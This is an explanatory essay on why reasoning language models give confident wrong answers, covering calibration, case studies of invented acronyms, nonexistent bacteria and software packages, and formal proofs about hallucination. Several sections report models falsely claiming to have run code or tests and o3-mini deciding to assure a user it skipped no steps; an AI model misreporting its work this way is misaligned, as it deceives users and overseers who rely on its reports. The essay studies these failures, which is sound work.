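# Why reasoning language models still give confident wrong answers, and whether this can be engineered away

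## What a confident wrong answer is

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek, produce text one word at a time. Many now work through a problem in writing before they reply. They answer most everyday questions correctly, but when they get one wrong, the reply often contains no warning.

PGGB stands for PanGenome Graph Builder, a program for comparing many genomes at once that Garrison, Guarracino and colleagues (2024) describe in *Building pangenome graphs*. On 11 November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked three assistants what the letters stand for, and they report the answers in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth". Claude said it was a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, the Privately Held Global Growth and Income Fund, although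 no word in that name begins with B. DeepSeek, with its reasoning mode on, began "Of course!" and answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy".

Each of the three replies is a *confident wrong answer*, meaning a false answer given without any signal of doubt that the user could act on. ChatGPT added that the letters can mean different things in different contexts, but this caveat is about the abbreviation and casts no doubt on the expansion ChatGPT gave. A reader who accepted the caveat would still think Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth is a real term.

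A *hallucination* is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact; OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) uses nearly the same definition. The term overlaps with "confident wrong answer" but differs from it, since an invented citation is a hallucination even in a reply that answers the user's question correctly. The assistants could have *abstained* when asked about PGGB, that is, declined to answer, either by saying "I don't know" or by asking where the user had come across the letters.

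### How a reasoning model is made

A *reasoning model* is a language model trained, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before its answer. Its making begins with pretraining. The developer runs an enormous body of text through the model and adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next word better (strictly each next token, which is a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole text is then the product of the probabilities of its words, each given the words before it:

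$$p(w_1 w_2 \ldots w_n)=\prod_i p(w_i \mid w_1 \ldots w_{i-1})$$

Nothing in this procedure labels a sentence true or false. Spelling mistakes disappear as models grow because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays, as OpenAI points out, do not. A model whose training text never included a person's birthday can still complete "was born on" with a date. The PGGB answers look like another example of this, since two of the three fit the four letters perfectly.

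Reinforcement learning comes next, on tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with a known result. Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *REIN*, use a common version of the method, called GRPO. The model writes a group of complete solutions to the same problem, sixteen in their case. A checker compares each final answer with the known one and hands out a reward $R$, and each solution $k$ then receives an "advantage", its reward relative to the rest of the group:

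$$A^{(k)} = \frac{R^{(k)} - \mathrm{mean}(R)}{\mathrm{std}(R) + \epsilon}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and four of the sixteen solutions are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.73 and each of the others about −0.58. Training makes the text of the right solutions more probable and the text of the others less probable. Because the checker compares only final answers, a solution that reaches the right number through a bad step gets full credit for every step, including the bad one. "I don't know" gets the same 0 as a wrong answer, and the argument that scoring favours guessing starts from this fact.

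Given a question, the finished model writes a chain of steps and then the reply. It produces both by repeatedly predicting the next word, and the words of the reply depend on the chain as well as the question. A mistake in the chain therefore becomes part of the text that shapes everything after it. The chain helps a great deal with hard problems, but Huang and colleagues observe that it can also make an unsupported conclusion look more plausible than it would have without the chain. The training recipe is still in use. OpenAI's launch page *GPT-6 Astra* credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work for a model that scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level mathematics.

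### Four sources of error

The PGGB answers come from a *missing fact*. Huang and colleagues call this knowledge hallucination and hold that further reasoning can only rationalise such an answer, not correct it. OpenAI reports a similar case in which a widely used chatbot gave three different wrong titles for the doctoral dissertation of Adam Kalai, an OpenAI researcher.

With a *faulty step* the model has what it needs, but one inference in this particular chain goes wrong and the conclusion inherits the mistake. Another attempt might well succeed, and Huang and colleagues build their test for the difference on that. If at least one of sixteen attempts is right, they count the question as within the model's reach; if none is, they count it as beyond. They acknowledge that the line moves with the number of attempts and the settings. There is a further problem, which is luck. On a yes-or-no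 question sixteen coin flips will almost certainly include a right answer, so the test can mistake guessing for knowledge. (The chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right goes by the name pass@k, and the far stricter chance that all *k* are right by the name pass^k.)

Another kind of confident wrong answer is the *false premise accepted*, in which the model goes along with a mistaken question. For example, a user might ask which version of Python removed the `for` loop, and the model might name one even though no version did. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports an honesty rate of 80.0% for that model on prompts with false premises, compared with 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. This is a large improvement, but the newer model still fails on one in five of these prompts.

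The last source is a *false report of what the model did*. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes a chat session in which an early snapshot of the model rewrote the computer opponent in a browser game. It produced two candidate strategies and wrote in its testing notes, "in my runs v2 wins decisively". It had not run either one, because the session had no tools for running code. Anthropic's researchers used a second system to translate the model's internal activity into words, and the translation at that passage read "fabricated-but-plausible experimental summary". If the translation is right, the network represented the absence of any run while it wrote the claim, so the error did not come from ignorance. But the translation is itself generated text, and one example is weak evidence.

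In training tasks shared by several Claude models, Anthropic found final reports that contradicted the model's actions in 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1 and 0.59% for the older Claude Opus 4.6. The detector flags only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. The rate also depends on the situation. When testers asked for work that required tools the model did not have, Mythos Preview avoided inventing them 84.8% of the time and Opus 4.6 only 26.0%, according to *Honesty & Hallucinations*. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (2025) documents assistants presenting invented output to ordinary users as the result of running code. Some users caught this, but others did not comment on it.

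Readers cannot tell what caused a wrong answer from the answer alone. Sánchez (2026) makes this point in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* about models that search a folder of financial documents. The model may never have found the right page, may have found it and misread it, or may have combined correct figures incorrectly. Sometimes the answer was correct and the grader rejected it. Telling these cases apart requires the chain of steps, a log of the tools used, or repeated attempts.

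### Three meanings of confidence

People who call a model confident may mean the *tone of its text*, which readers notice first and which can stay the same whether or not the content is true. Sánchez used Claude Fable 5 to help write the study, and in the same exchange the model gave accurate tables of results and three unsupported claims about how the study worked, with no obvious change in tone. This is a single case, so it doesn't show how often this happens. *What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (2026) lists "false assurance" among the failures of coding agents, such as an agent that presented code as ready for production after introducing 16 high-severity vulnerabilities.

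They may also mean the *stated percentage* a model writes when asked how sure it is, from 0 to 100. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, argues that this number is only more generated text, because the model has learned how people express confidence and not how often they are right. There is some support for this in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), where 91.4% of the confidences that non-reasoning chat models stated were multiples of five, which is how people round. For reasoning models the share was 61.1%. The number can also depend on who gave the answer. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models' confidence in one cluster of wrong answers was close to 0 when the answer came from the user and as high as 60% when it came from the assistant.

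The third meaning is the *probability the model assigns to its words*, the quantity in the pretraining formula. It needs no question to the model, but it is awkward to read. Twenty words at 95% each multiply to about 36%, and that low figure may reflect only that there were many ways to phrase the sentence. *EpiCaR* (2026) gets round this by asking the model whether its answer is correct and comparing the probabilities of the two possible replies:

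$$c = \frac{P(\text{yes})}{P(\text{yes}) + P(\text{no})}$$

If "yes" has probability 0.6 and "no" 0.2, then $c$ is 0.75, whichever word the model goes on to print.

In practice, the confidence percentage a model states differs from the confidence implied by its word probabilities. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), models of three to nine billion parameters, small by current standards, state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether they are right or wrong. The spread of their word probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones substantially better. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traces part of this gap to a small set of internal components that produce the stated confidence and respond little to whether the answer is correct. Intervening on ten of them considerably reduced the problem.

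*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) compared reasoning models' stated confidence with their word probabilities across seven pairings of a model with a benchmark. In four of them, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones better than word probabilities did. This is probably because a reasoning model settles its doubts during its chain of thought, so the probability of the final answer word no longer reflects them.

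### Calibration

*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often its answers are right. Of 100 answers given at 90% confidence, 90 should be right. If only 70 are, the model is *overconfident* by 20 percentage points. Kalai and colleagues explain the idea with a weather forecaster, following the statistician Philip Dawid. By Dawid's standard, it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, and likewise for every other figure. This is stricter than requiring only that the average forecast match the share of rainy days.

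Two current models show why the stricter version matters. Sánchez asked 41 questions three times each, supplying only the documents that held the answers. GPT-5.6 Sol's stated confidence averaged 98.5%, but it was right 82.9% of the time, making it overconfident by about 16 points. Fable 5 appeared well calibrated when its stated confidence was 90% or more, averaging 94.5% confidence and 94.8% accuracy. When its stated confidence was between 80% and 89%, it averaged 86% but got only 13 of 20 answers right, making it overconfident by 21 points. Twenty answers is a small sample. The grader also tended to reject correct answers in an unexpected format, so some of the measured overconfidence may be due to grading errors.

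*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* reports an average correlation of 0.94 between stated confidence and the chance of being right in five reasoning models, compared with 0.48 in the other models. This is good evidence that the reasoning models' percentages carry information, but it does not show that they are calibrated. For example, a model that states 98% confidence on questions it gets right 80% of the time, and 88% on questions it gets right 70% of the time, has a perfect correlation but is overconfident by 18 points throughout.

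### Accuracy, calibration and abstention

Suppose three models, Ada, Ben and Cleo, each face 100 questions. Ada answers all of them and gets 95 right, but marks every answer "60% sure". It is badly underconfident, and it still gives five wrong answers. Ben also answers everything, gets 10 right, and marks each answer "10% sure". Ben is perfectly calibrated and nearly useless, but none of its 90 errors is a confident wrong answer, because each comes with a warning that users can act on. Cleo answers only the 20 questions it can get right and declines the other 80, but marks each answer "50% sure". It never states a falsehood, yet its accuracy is 20% and its calibration is poor. Kalai and colleagues give the extreme cases: a model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error, while one that is always right and always states 0% has the maximum. They add that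 in many applications it may be better to withhold the always-wrong model's answers, particularly from users who disregard low-confidence warnings.

Real models also differ in this way. Kalai and colleagues tested two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, first with the question alone and then with an instruction to make a best guess if unsure. The figures are shares of all questions.

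| Model and instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, question alone | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, question alone | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

In the first comparison, o4-mini has the higher overall accuracy, but it got about 21% of the questions it answered right, while GPT-5-mini got about 43%. A one-sentence instruction to guess, placed in the prompt, then removed nearly all of GPT-5-mini's abstentions and raised its errors almost to o4-mini's level, with no change to what the model had learned.

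Abstaining well doesn't require much knowledge. OpenAI gives the example of a question in Māori. A small model with no Māori can decline, whereas a model with a little Māori has to estimate how likely its answer is to be right. A newer model can also abstain less than its predecessor. On AA-Omniscience, a factual benchmark that allows no web search, Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave more right answers and more wrong ones. Its net score, right answers minus wrong ones, was slightly lower, but the difference was within the error bars.

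## Errors on practical technical tasks

In technical work, a person or program usually goes on to use the wrong answer, such as a block of code, an install command or a database entry. Some errors show up immediately because the code won't load, while others can go unnoticed in a database for years.

### A Python request with two flaws

Python's asyncio library lets a single thread handle many jobs that spend most of their time waiting, such as network requests. Its *event loop* runs one job until that job has to wait, then switches to another, so a job that never pauses stops everything else on the thread. Programs can also use asyncio to start other programs, called child processes. Until recently, a component called a child watcher detected when a child process ended. Programmers could supply their own watcher by writing an *event loop policy*, an object with a method called `get_child_watcher()`.

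*Bigger models are not the way* (arrowtsx.dev, 2026) includes a June 2026 test in which Oliver Shrimpton asked two reasoning models to design such a policy. The request had odd conditions. GLM-5.2's reply quotes one of them, a "non-yielding read loop" that used neither `asyncio.create_task` nor raw `select` or `poll` calls.

DeepSeek V4 Pro reasoned for nearly four minutes, used about 7,700 tokens and went straight into code. GLM-5.2 reasoned for 12 seconds and used 799 tokens. GLM-5.2's reply promised a production-ready implementation but also warned that a literal reading of the conditions would be unsound. A read loop that never yields blocks the event loop's thread, which the child-process machinery also needs, so the program deadlocks. Shrimpton marked GLM-5.2's answer as correct and DeepSeek's as a hallucination.

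Another problem is that the seventh line of DeepSeek's program imports `AbstractChildWatcher`, a class that Python 3.14 removed. The Python documentation's *Pending removal in Python 3.14* had listed both this class and `get_child_watcher()`, and the 3.14 release notes confirm their removal. That version came out in October 2025, eight months before the test. On Python 3.14, the program therefore stops with an error at the import, before any of its own logic has run. The import still works on 3.12 and 3.13.

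So the request itself was out of date. On Python 3.14 a programmer can still write a method named `get_child_watcher()`, but asyncio no longer uses it. The Python documentation's *Pending removal in Python 3.16* lists the whole policy system for removal in that version and recommends passing a `loop_factory` to `asyncio.run()` instead. A good answer would have included a question about which version of Python the user had. Shrimpton's explanation of DeepSeek's error covers only the blocking loop. GLM-5.2's promise is also somewhat doubtful, because such a policy could be ready for production only on Python 3.13 or older.

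DeepSeek accepted a false premise and also missed a fact. Loading the file in a current version of Python would have exposed the missing class in under a second. The blocking problem is harder to judge, because DeepSeek's program also imports `threading`, which suggests an attempt to move some of the work to a second thread, and the post doesn't describe running either program.

One blogger ran this test once per model, at temperature 1, where the same prompt produces different text each time. Even if both models failed on half of all attempts, one such test in four would show DeepSeek failing and GLM-5.2 succeeding. The instructions described the model as a highly capable coding assistant but didn't tell it what to do with an impossible request. One reader suggested adding that "this is impossible" would be a useful answer.

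Shrimpton concluded more broadly that bigger models are more prone to hallucination. The post cites hallucination rates on AA-Omniscience of 94% for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 28% for GLM-5.2, which has about half as many parameters. These rates are the share of wrong answers among the questions a model either got wrong or declined to answer. In the Hacker News thread that oshrimpton (2026) opened about the post, a commenter noted that DeepSeek V4 Flash, less than half the size of GLM-5.2, does even worse. The same commenter recalculated the rates as shares of all questions. Claude Opus 4.8 has a higher rate than GLM-5.2 on the benchmark's own measure, 36% to 28%, but it gave wrong answers to about 19% of all questions, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2, because it answered more questions correctly. oshrimpton agreed that size was not the direct cause. Another commenter had found GLM-5.2 unusually prone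 to changing the user's requirements without saying so, for instance by building an app with a framework the user had not requested.

### Microbes that do not exist

Requests that rest on something false are easy to produce in bulk. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* (Münch, Safaei and colleagues, 2026) used 200 made-up names of bacterial species, fifty of each of four types. The names were pairs of English words ("Amber Field"), invented Latin (*Solispira lumina*), a real genus with an invented species (*Mycobacterium ferrum*), or an invented genus with a real species name (*Temporibacter coli*). The researchers asked 57 models, released between 2023 and 2025, to rate their knowledge of each species as limited, moderate or extensive, or to answer "NA" if the name did not belong to a recognised species.

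The hallucination rate was the share of all 200 names for which a model answered anything other than "NA". Rates ran from 0.5% for GPT-5-nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Across all the models, about a third of answers were hallucinations, but that average depends mostly on which models the researchers included.

Reasoning models rejected the most fake names, with GPT-5-nano at 99.5%, GPT-5 at 97.5% and Grok 4 at 96%. But these scores don't show that reasoning itself helped. In a separate comparison of prompt wordings, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku, which do not reason before they answer, were wrong on at most 1.5% of the names. GPT-5-nano was also more reluctant to claim knowledge. On real species, it answered "NA" about twice as often as most other models, and a model that answered "NA" to everything would have scored perfectly on the fake names.

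The measure also counts mild and serious errors equally. A model that rates its knowledge of *Mycobacterium ferrum* as "limited" is wrong, because there is nothing to know, but the user has at least been told to expect little. A rating of "extensive" is a fully confident wrong answer.

Permission to abstain did not always help. Llama 3 8B, another small model, accepted 98% of the fake names under the shortest prompt. Under a longer prompt that explicitly allowed "NA" for unrecognised names, it still accepted 97.5%. Under the most detailed prompt, which added concrete criteria such as the number of published articles, it accepted 74%. A person could have checked any of these names in the standard list of bacterial names.

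Münch and colleagues then tested the models on a task biologists need done, filling in missing traits of real species from the name alone. Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned biosafety levels, which determine how strictly a laboratory must contain an organism. It identified all eight level-3 species in the data, but it also put *Brucella cytisi* at level 3, when the reference data have it at level 1. Taxonomists had recently moved this species into *Brucella*, a genus that includes dangerous pathogens, and the researchers think the model judged it by its relatives. The model filled in a missing fact by guessing from the name, and a single label in a table left no room to say so.

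The researchers used Grok 3 mini, a reasoning model, for a larger set of 15,256 poorly documented species. They kept only the entries for species on which the model rated its knowledge as extensive, which left 1,382 new entries. They checked a sample against the literature with the help of another AI system that could search the web. The literature supported 21 of the 26 high-confidence entries that had a clear result. Most of the contradicted entries concerned cell shape, where the model had generalised from the genus. The sample is small, but at the same error rate, more than 250 of the 1,382 entries would be wrong.

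The self-ratings were still useful. Across models, balanced accuracy (accuracy averaged over categories, so that common ones don't dominate) rose from 72.6% for species rated "limited" to 79.7% for those rated "extensive". For Gram staining, a standard test for classifying bacteria, keeping only the "extensive" species raised the best model's score from 69.5% to 98.1%. But the same filter lowered the score for tolerance of extreme environments by 7 points, so it isn't reliable for every trait.

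### Software packages that do not exist

Programmers install ready-made software packages from public registries, chiefly PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript, with a one-line command. Models that write code often write this command too, and they sometimes make up the package name. Anyone can register an unused name for free, so an attacker who learns which names models invent can publish malware under one of them and wait for somebody to run the command. Security researchers call this *slopsquatting*.

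In a study published in 2025, Spracklen and colleagues checked whether the software packages named in 576,000 code samples from 16 models of the previous two years existed. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models.

The newest measurement is in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026). In April 2026 Churilov put the same set of about 40,000 programming questions to five newer models, and in November checked the package names in their answers against the live registries. A name counted as invented only if two different look-ups failed to find it in two separate rounds, or if someone had registered it after the model wrote it.

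| Model | Reasoning setting | Invented, share of packages named | Replies with an invented package | Refused or gave no usable code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | off | 3.63% | 2.34% | 1.27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | off | 4.09% | 2.75% | 18.77% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | default | 4.77% | 3.39% | 8.11% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | default | 4.80% | 2.66% | 1.97% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | minimal | 5.02% | 2.15% | 31.51% |

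GPT-5.4-mini ranks worst of the five on the first measure but best on the second. It gave no usable code for nearly a third of the questions, and replies without code contain no package names.

Open models have caught up, with DeepSeek now level with the commercial ones. The best commercial rates are still close to GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% in the older study. The new figures are weak evidence about reasoning models, because both Claude models ran without extended reasoning and GPT-5.4-mini ran at its lowest reasoning setting to save money. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which reasons by default, ranked in the middle. No one has yet shown how increasing a single model's reasoning changes its rate on these tasks.

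All five models invented the same 104 package names. More than half of these differ from a real package's name by one character. Others misapply a naming convention. For example, the JavaScript framework Ember has modules with names like `@ember/service`, and models write commands to install them separately, although they come only inside Ember's main package. Churilov suggests that models from different companies learn such mistakes from the same public text. If so, no single company can remove them by adjusting its own model. Of the four sources of error, these mistakes fall under missing facts, because the models have learned what package names look like but not which ones exist.

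Some of the apparent errors were the researcher's own mistakes. Earlier versions of the study reported rates of 4.62% to 6.10%, about a quarter higher than the corrected ones. The largest single cause of the overcount was that Python code can refer to a package by a different name from the one used to install it. For example, the package installed as PyYAML is imported with `import yaml`. The earlier versions counted such correct lines as hallucinations.

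Querying the registry exposes an invented name only while nobody has registered it. Of 2,282 invented names, 25 were registered within about six months, and at least one of the new packages contained malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names previously used for malware. *PackMonitor* (2026) describes a system designed to block invented names as the model writes. It also counts a package from the wrong ecosystem, such as a JavaScript package recommended for a Python program, as a hallucination. Checking only whether the name exists somewhere would miss this error.

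### Reports of work that never happened

Claude Mythos 5.1's account of test runs it had not made has well-known precedents. In April 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, published *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model*. The version of OpenAI's o3 that Transluce tested had no tool for running code, but it repeatedly claimed to have run code. In one conversation it said it had done this on a 2021 MacBook Pro, outside ChatGPT, and copied the numbers into its answer. Transluce suggested that this happened partly because OpenAI's reasoning models dropped their chain of thought after each reply. When a user asked how the model had reached a result, it no longer had that record and could only produce a plausible account.

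A log of tool calls would have settled the matter by showing that the model made none. The finding attracted attention partly because o3 also made more false statements than its predecessor, o1, on PersonQA, OpenAI's internal test of facts about people. Willison (2025) quotes hallucination rates of 0.33 for o3 and 0.16 for o1.

Halstead and Westover asked o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI reasoning model, to look for the factors of 6,340,427 without skipping steps. It answered that the number was prime, but the number equals 1861 × 3407. Proving by trial division that a number of this size is prime requires testing all of the nearly 370 primes up to 2,518. According to the summary of its reasoning, o3-mini made some rough checks, noted that it had skipped steps against instructions, and then decided to tell the user that it had skipped none.

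The two errors need different checks. A few lines of code would have found the factors, but they would not have revealed the false assurance, which would have been just as false if the number had been prime. Only the reasoning showed that the assurance was false, and Halstead and Westover quote a summary of that reasoning rather than the full chain of steps. They say they picked the example because it is blatant, but that the same prompt often produced the assurance and the model consistently failed to find any factors.

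### What the cases share, and how far they reach

In nearly all of these cases the false part has the right form, so a user can't detect it by judging how competent the answer looks. `AbstractChildWatcher` used to be a real class, *Mycobacterium ferrum* follows the rules for naming bacteria, and many of the invented packages differ from real ones by a letter. The false statement that no steps were skipped is also one that a careful piece of work would end with.

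The checks were easy (loading the file, looking up the name, querying the registry, dividing), but it is hard to know which claims need checking. Nothing in DeepSeek's program made the seventh import look more suspect than the sixth. The reported cases may also make checking look easier than it usually is, because people write up the errors they catch, and they catch the ones that are easy to check. A subtle mistake in a circuit design or a statistical analysis may never be reported.

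For the same reason, anecdotes can't show how often models fail. Claude Haiku 4.5 invented the smallest share of the packages it named, but about 935 of its 39,969 replies still contained at least one invented package. Someone who collected only those replies would have hundreds of examples of an error the model avoided 97.7% of the time. A single trial is just as uninformative, because one failure in one attempt is statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a failure rate anywhere between 2.5% and 100%.

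The cases also cannot show a trend over time. The models range from 2023 releases to GLM-5.2, tested in mid-2026, but apart from the two package studies, each case used a different task, and results depend heavily on the task. In Churilov's data, the share of named packages that were invented was roughly twice as high for questions written by a language model as for questions taken from the programming forum Stack Overflow. The cases do show that these errors can happen, including in models that reason at length before they answer.

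## The mathematical case that errors cannot be eliminated

Individual cases don't show whether better engineering could remove such errors altogether. Several proofs that appear to rule this out are mathematically sound, but each covers only one kind of model and one kind of error, so it is easy to conclude more from them than they establish.

### A truth built to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) treats a language model as a computable function, meaning a procedure that takes any string of text and returns another after finitely many steps. A "ground truth" function $f$ gives the one correct reply to each string. The paper defines a model as hallucinating if, however long it is trained, its reply to at least one string differs from $f$'s.

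The proof is a diagonal argument, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. Imagine an endless table with a row for every model, counting each stage of a model's training as a separate model, and a column for every possible question. Its corner might look like this, with numbers standing in for replies:

| | Question 0 | Question 1 | Question 2 |
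|---|---|---|---|
| Model 0 | **4** | 7 | 1 |
| Model 1 | 4 | **2** | 9 |
| Model 2 | 0 | 2 | **5** |
| Correct answer | 5 | 3 | 6 |

Each correct answer is one more than the bold number in its column, so model 0 is wrong on question 0, model 1 is wrong on question 1, and so on for every model in the infinite list. The correct answers are computable, since a program can find model 7, run it on question 7 and add one to its reply. Xu and colleagues then strengthen the construction by making the correct answer to each question differ from the replies of all the models up to and including the one with the same number. Model 7, for example, is then wrong on question 7 and every question after it.

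The argument covers any collection of models that a program can list, which includes every model now in use. It does not depend on size, training data or method, so changing any of these would not eliminate errors. Xu and colleagues conclude that a model cannot eliminate its errors by writing out a chain of thought or by checking its own answers.

The proof's weakness is that it chooses the correct answers to contradict the models' replies. For example, the answer to question 0 is 5 only because model 0 replied 4. The proof doesn't show that birthdays, package names or the contents of a Python release depend on models' replies in this way. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but this justifies the conclusion only for a model that has to solve every computable problem.

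A better version of the argument uses the halting problem, which was not constructed to make a model fail. Alan Turing proved in the 1930s that no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A model that must answer yes or no to every such question will therefore get some wrong. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) treats this point as classical. Xu and colleagues add tasks that are solvable in principle but take too long, such as writing out every string of 100 letters from a two-letter alphabet. There are more than $10^{30}$ such strings, so the sensible reply is to decline.

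Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result does not account for errors on problems a model can compute. The invented bacteria and software packages were all errors of this kind. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) extends the conclusion to such errors. It treats hallucination as a structural limitation because no finite model can match every computable function, and then turns to invented court cases and drug interactions. But the list of decided court cases is finite, and a simple program could search it.

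### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

The diagonal argument also doesn't establish how often users meet errors, because a model can be wrong on infinitely many questions that users rarely ask. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) illustrate this with a probability distribution in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. Suppose users ask question 0 half the time, question 1 a quarter of the time, question 2 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is wrong on question 20 and every later one fails on infinitely many questions, but the chance that a user asks any of them is $(1/2)^{20}$, about one in a million. If users mostly asked the later questions, the same model would usually be wrong.

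Suzuki and colleagues then prove that some training method can make the probability of an error arbitrarily small, whatever the truth is and whatever mix of questions users ask, given enough correct training data. Their method memorises question-and-answer pairs, repeats the stored answer when a question matches one it has stored, and otherwise returns an empty string. Very long questions are rare and there are only finitely many short ones, so a large enough sample contains nearly every question users are likely to ask.

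A "large enough" training set can be huge. With 26 letters and a space, there are about $4 \times 10^{28}$ different strings of 20 characters, and most questions are longer than that. Suzuki and colleagues accept this, and they show that no method does much better without further assumptions about language. They offer the memoriser only to rebut the diagonal argument. The rebuttal succeeds because both results hold for the same models at once, so the diagonal argument cannot explain why errors are common. But the memoriser gives little reason to expect that errors will become negligible in practice, since real training data leaves a great many questions uncovered.

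They also compare the situation with data compression, where engineers accept a scheme that garbles some messages if those messages almost never occur. The comparison holds for ordinary use, but less well when an attacker can search for inputs that cause errors.

### Why producing true text is harder than recognising it

Kalai and colleagues prove a lower bound on the error rate. The proof is based on the idea that a model cannot reliably produce true statements unless it can in some way tell them from false ones.

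Let $V$ be the set of valid texts and $E$ the set of plausible but false ones, and suppose that the training source contains no errors at all. Now imagine a test in which half the items come from the training source and half are random picks from $E$. The task is to decide for each item: is it valid? Kalai and colleagues need no separate program to take this test, because they use the model's own probabilities. A text counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above $1/|E|$, where $|E|$ is the number of false texts, and as an error otherwise. Their Theorem 1 states that

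$$\text{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\text{err}_{\text{iiv}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

Here $\text{err}$ is the probability that the model produces a false text, and $\text{err}_{\text{iiv}}$ is the share of test items that it misclassifies. The ratio $|V|/|E|$ is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The term $\delta$ is the difference between the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold and the share of the training source that does.

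The proof treats the texts above and below the threshold separately. The test presents each false text above the threshold with probability $1/(2|E|)$, while the model produces it with probability greater than $1/|E|$. These texts therefore add at least twice as much to the model's error rate as to its misclassification rate.

The misclassified items below the threshold are valid texts. If they make up a share $P$ of the training source, they make up $P/2$ of the test. By the definition of $\delta$, at least $P - \delta$ of the model's output also lies below the threshold. Valid texts account for at most $|V|/|E|$ of this output, because there are at most $|V|$ of them and each has a probability of at most $1/|E|$. The rest, at least $P - \delta - |V|/|E|$, must be false. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

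The formula also works for replies to a single question. Suppose someone asks for a birthday that the model never met in training. There are 364 wrong dates and two valid replies, the right date and "I don't know". Suppose too that the training source always gives the date. Three possible models then compare as follows:

| What the model does | False replies | $\delta$ | Minimum guaranteed by the theorem |
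|---|---|---|---|
| Picks each of the 365 dates equally often | 99.7% | 0 | 99.5% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 100% | 1 | none |
| Always says "I don't know" | 0% | 1 | none |

The theorem is almost exact for the model that guesses evenly. It guarantees nothing about the other two, which have the same $\delta$ even though one is always wrong and the other never is. A large $\delta$ makes it possible for a model to avoid errors, but isn't evidence that it does.

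Pretraining pushes $\delta$ towards zero. One way to adjust a model slightly is to multiply the probabilities of all the texts above the threshold by a number close to 1, then rescale all the probabilities so that they still sum to 1. Kalai and colleagues show that $\delta$ is the slope of the training loss under this change, so if $\delta$ is not zero, some small adjustment of this kind would lower the loss. OpenAI points to GPT-4, whose probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well after pretraining and less well after reinforcement learning.

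Kalai and colleagues describe $\delta$ as a weak measure of miscalibration, but in these theorems calibration is a property of the probabilities that a pretrained model gives to texts, not of its stated confidence. A model that gave every text the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero without having learned anything about the language. The model that always says "I don't know" has the worst possible $\delta$, even though its reply is honest. When they write that a well-aligned model should be poorly calibrated, they mean calibration in this sense, not that the model should misstate its confidence.

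### Facts that appear only once

To get a number out of Theorem 1, one has to know how badly a model would do on the test of validity. Kalai and colleagues can work this out for *arbitrary facts*, where each question has a single right answer and no other text offers a clue to it. Birthdays come close. Let $N$ be the number of training examples, and let the *singleton rate* sr be the share of them that answer a question which no other example answers. Theorem 3 states that, with a probability of at least 99%,

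$$\text{err} \;\ge\; \text{sr} - \frac{2}{\min_c |E_c|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

where $\min_c |E_c|$ is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has. Take 100 million training examples about birthdays, 20 million of which give a birthday that appears nowhere else. There are 364 wrong dates per person, and after pretraining $\delta$ should be close to zero:

$$0.20 - \frac{2}{364} - \frac{35 + 6\ln 10^8}{\sqrt{10^8}} \approx 0.200 - 0.005 - 0.015 = 0.18$$

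At least 18% of the model's replies are therefore false if questions arrive in the same proportions as in the training data. With one million examples, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 8%, because the theorem's allowance for chance is then larger. Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated model whose error rate, with the figures above, is at most about 20.1%, so the 18% minimum is close to the lowest error rate a calibrated model can achieve.

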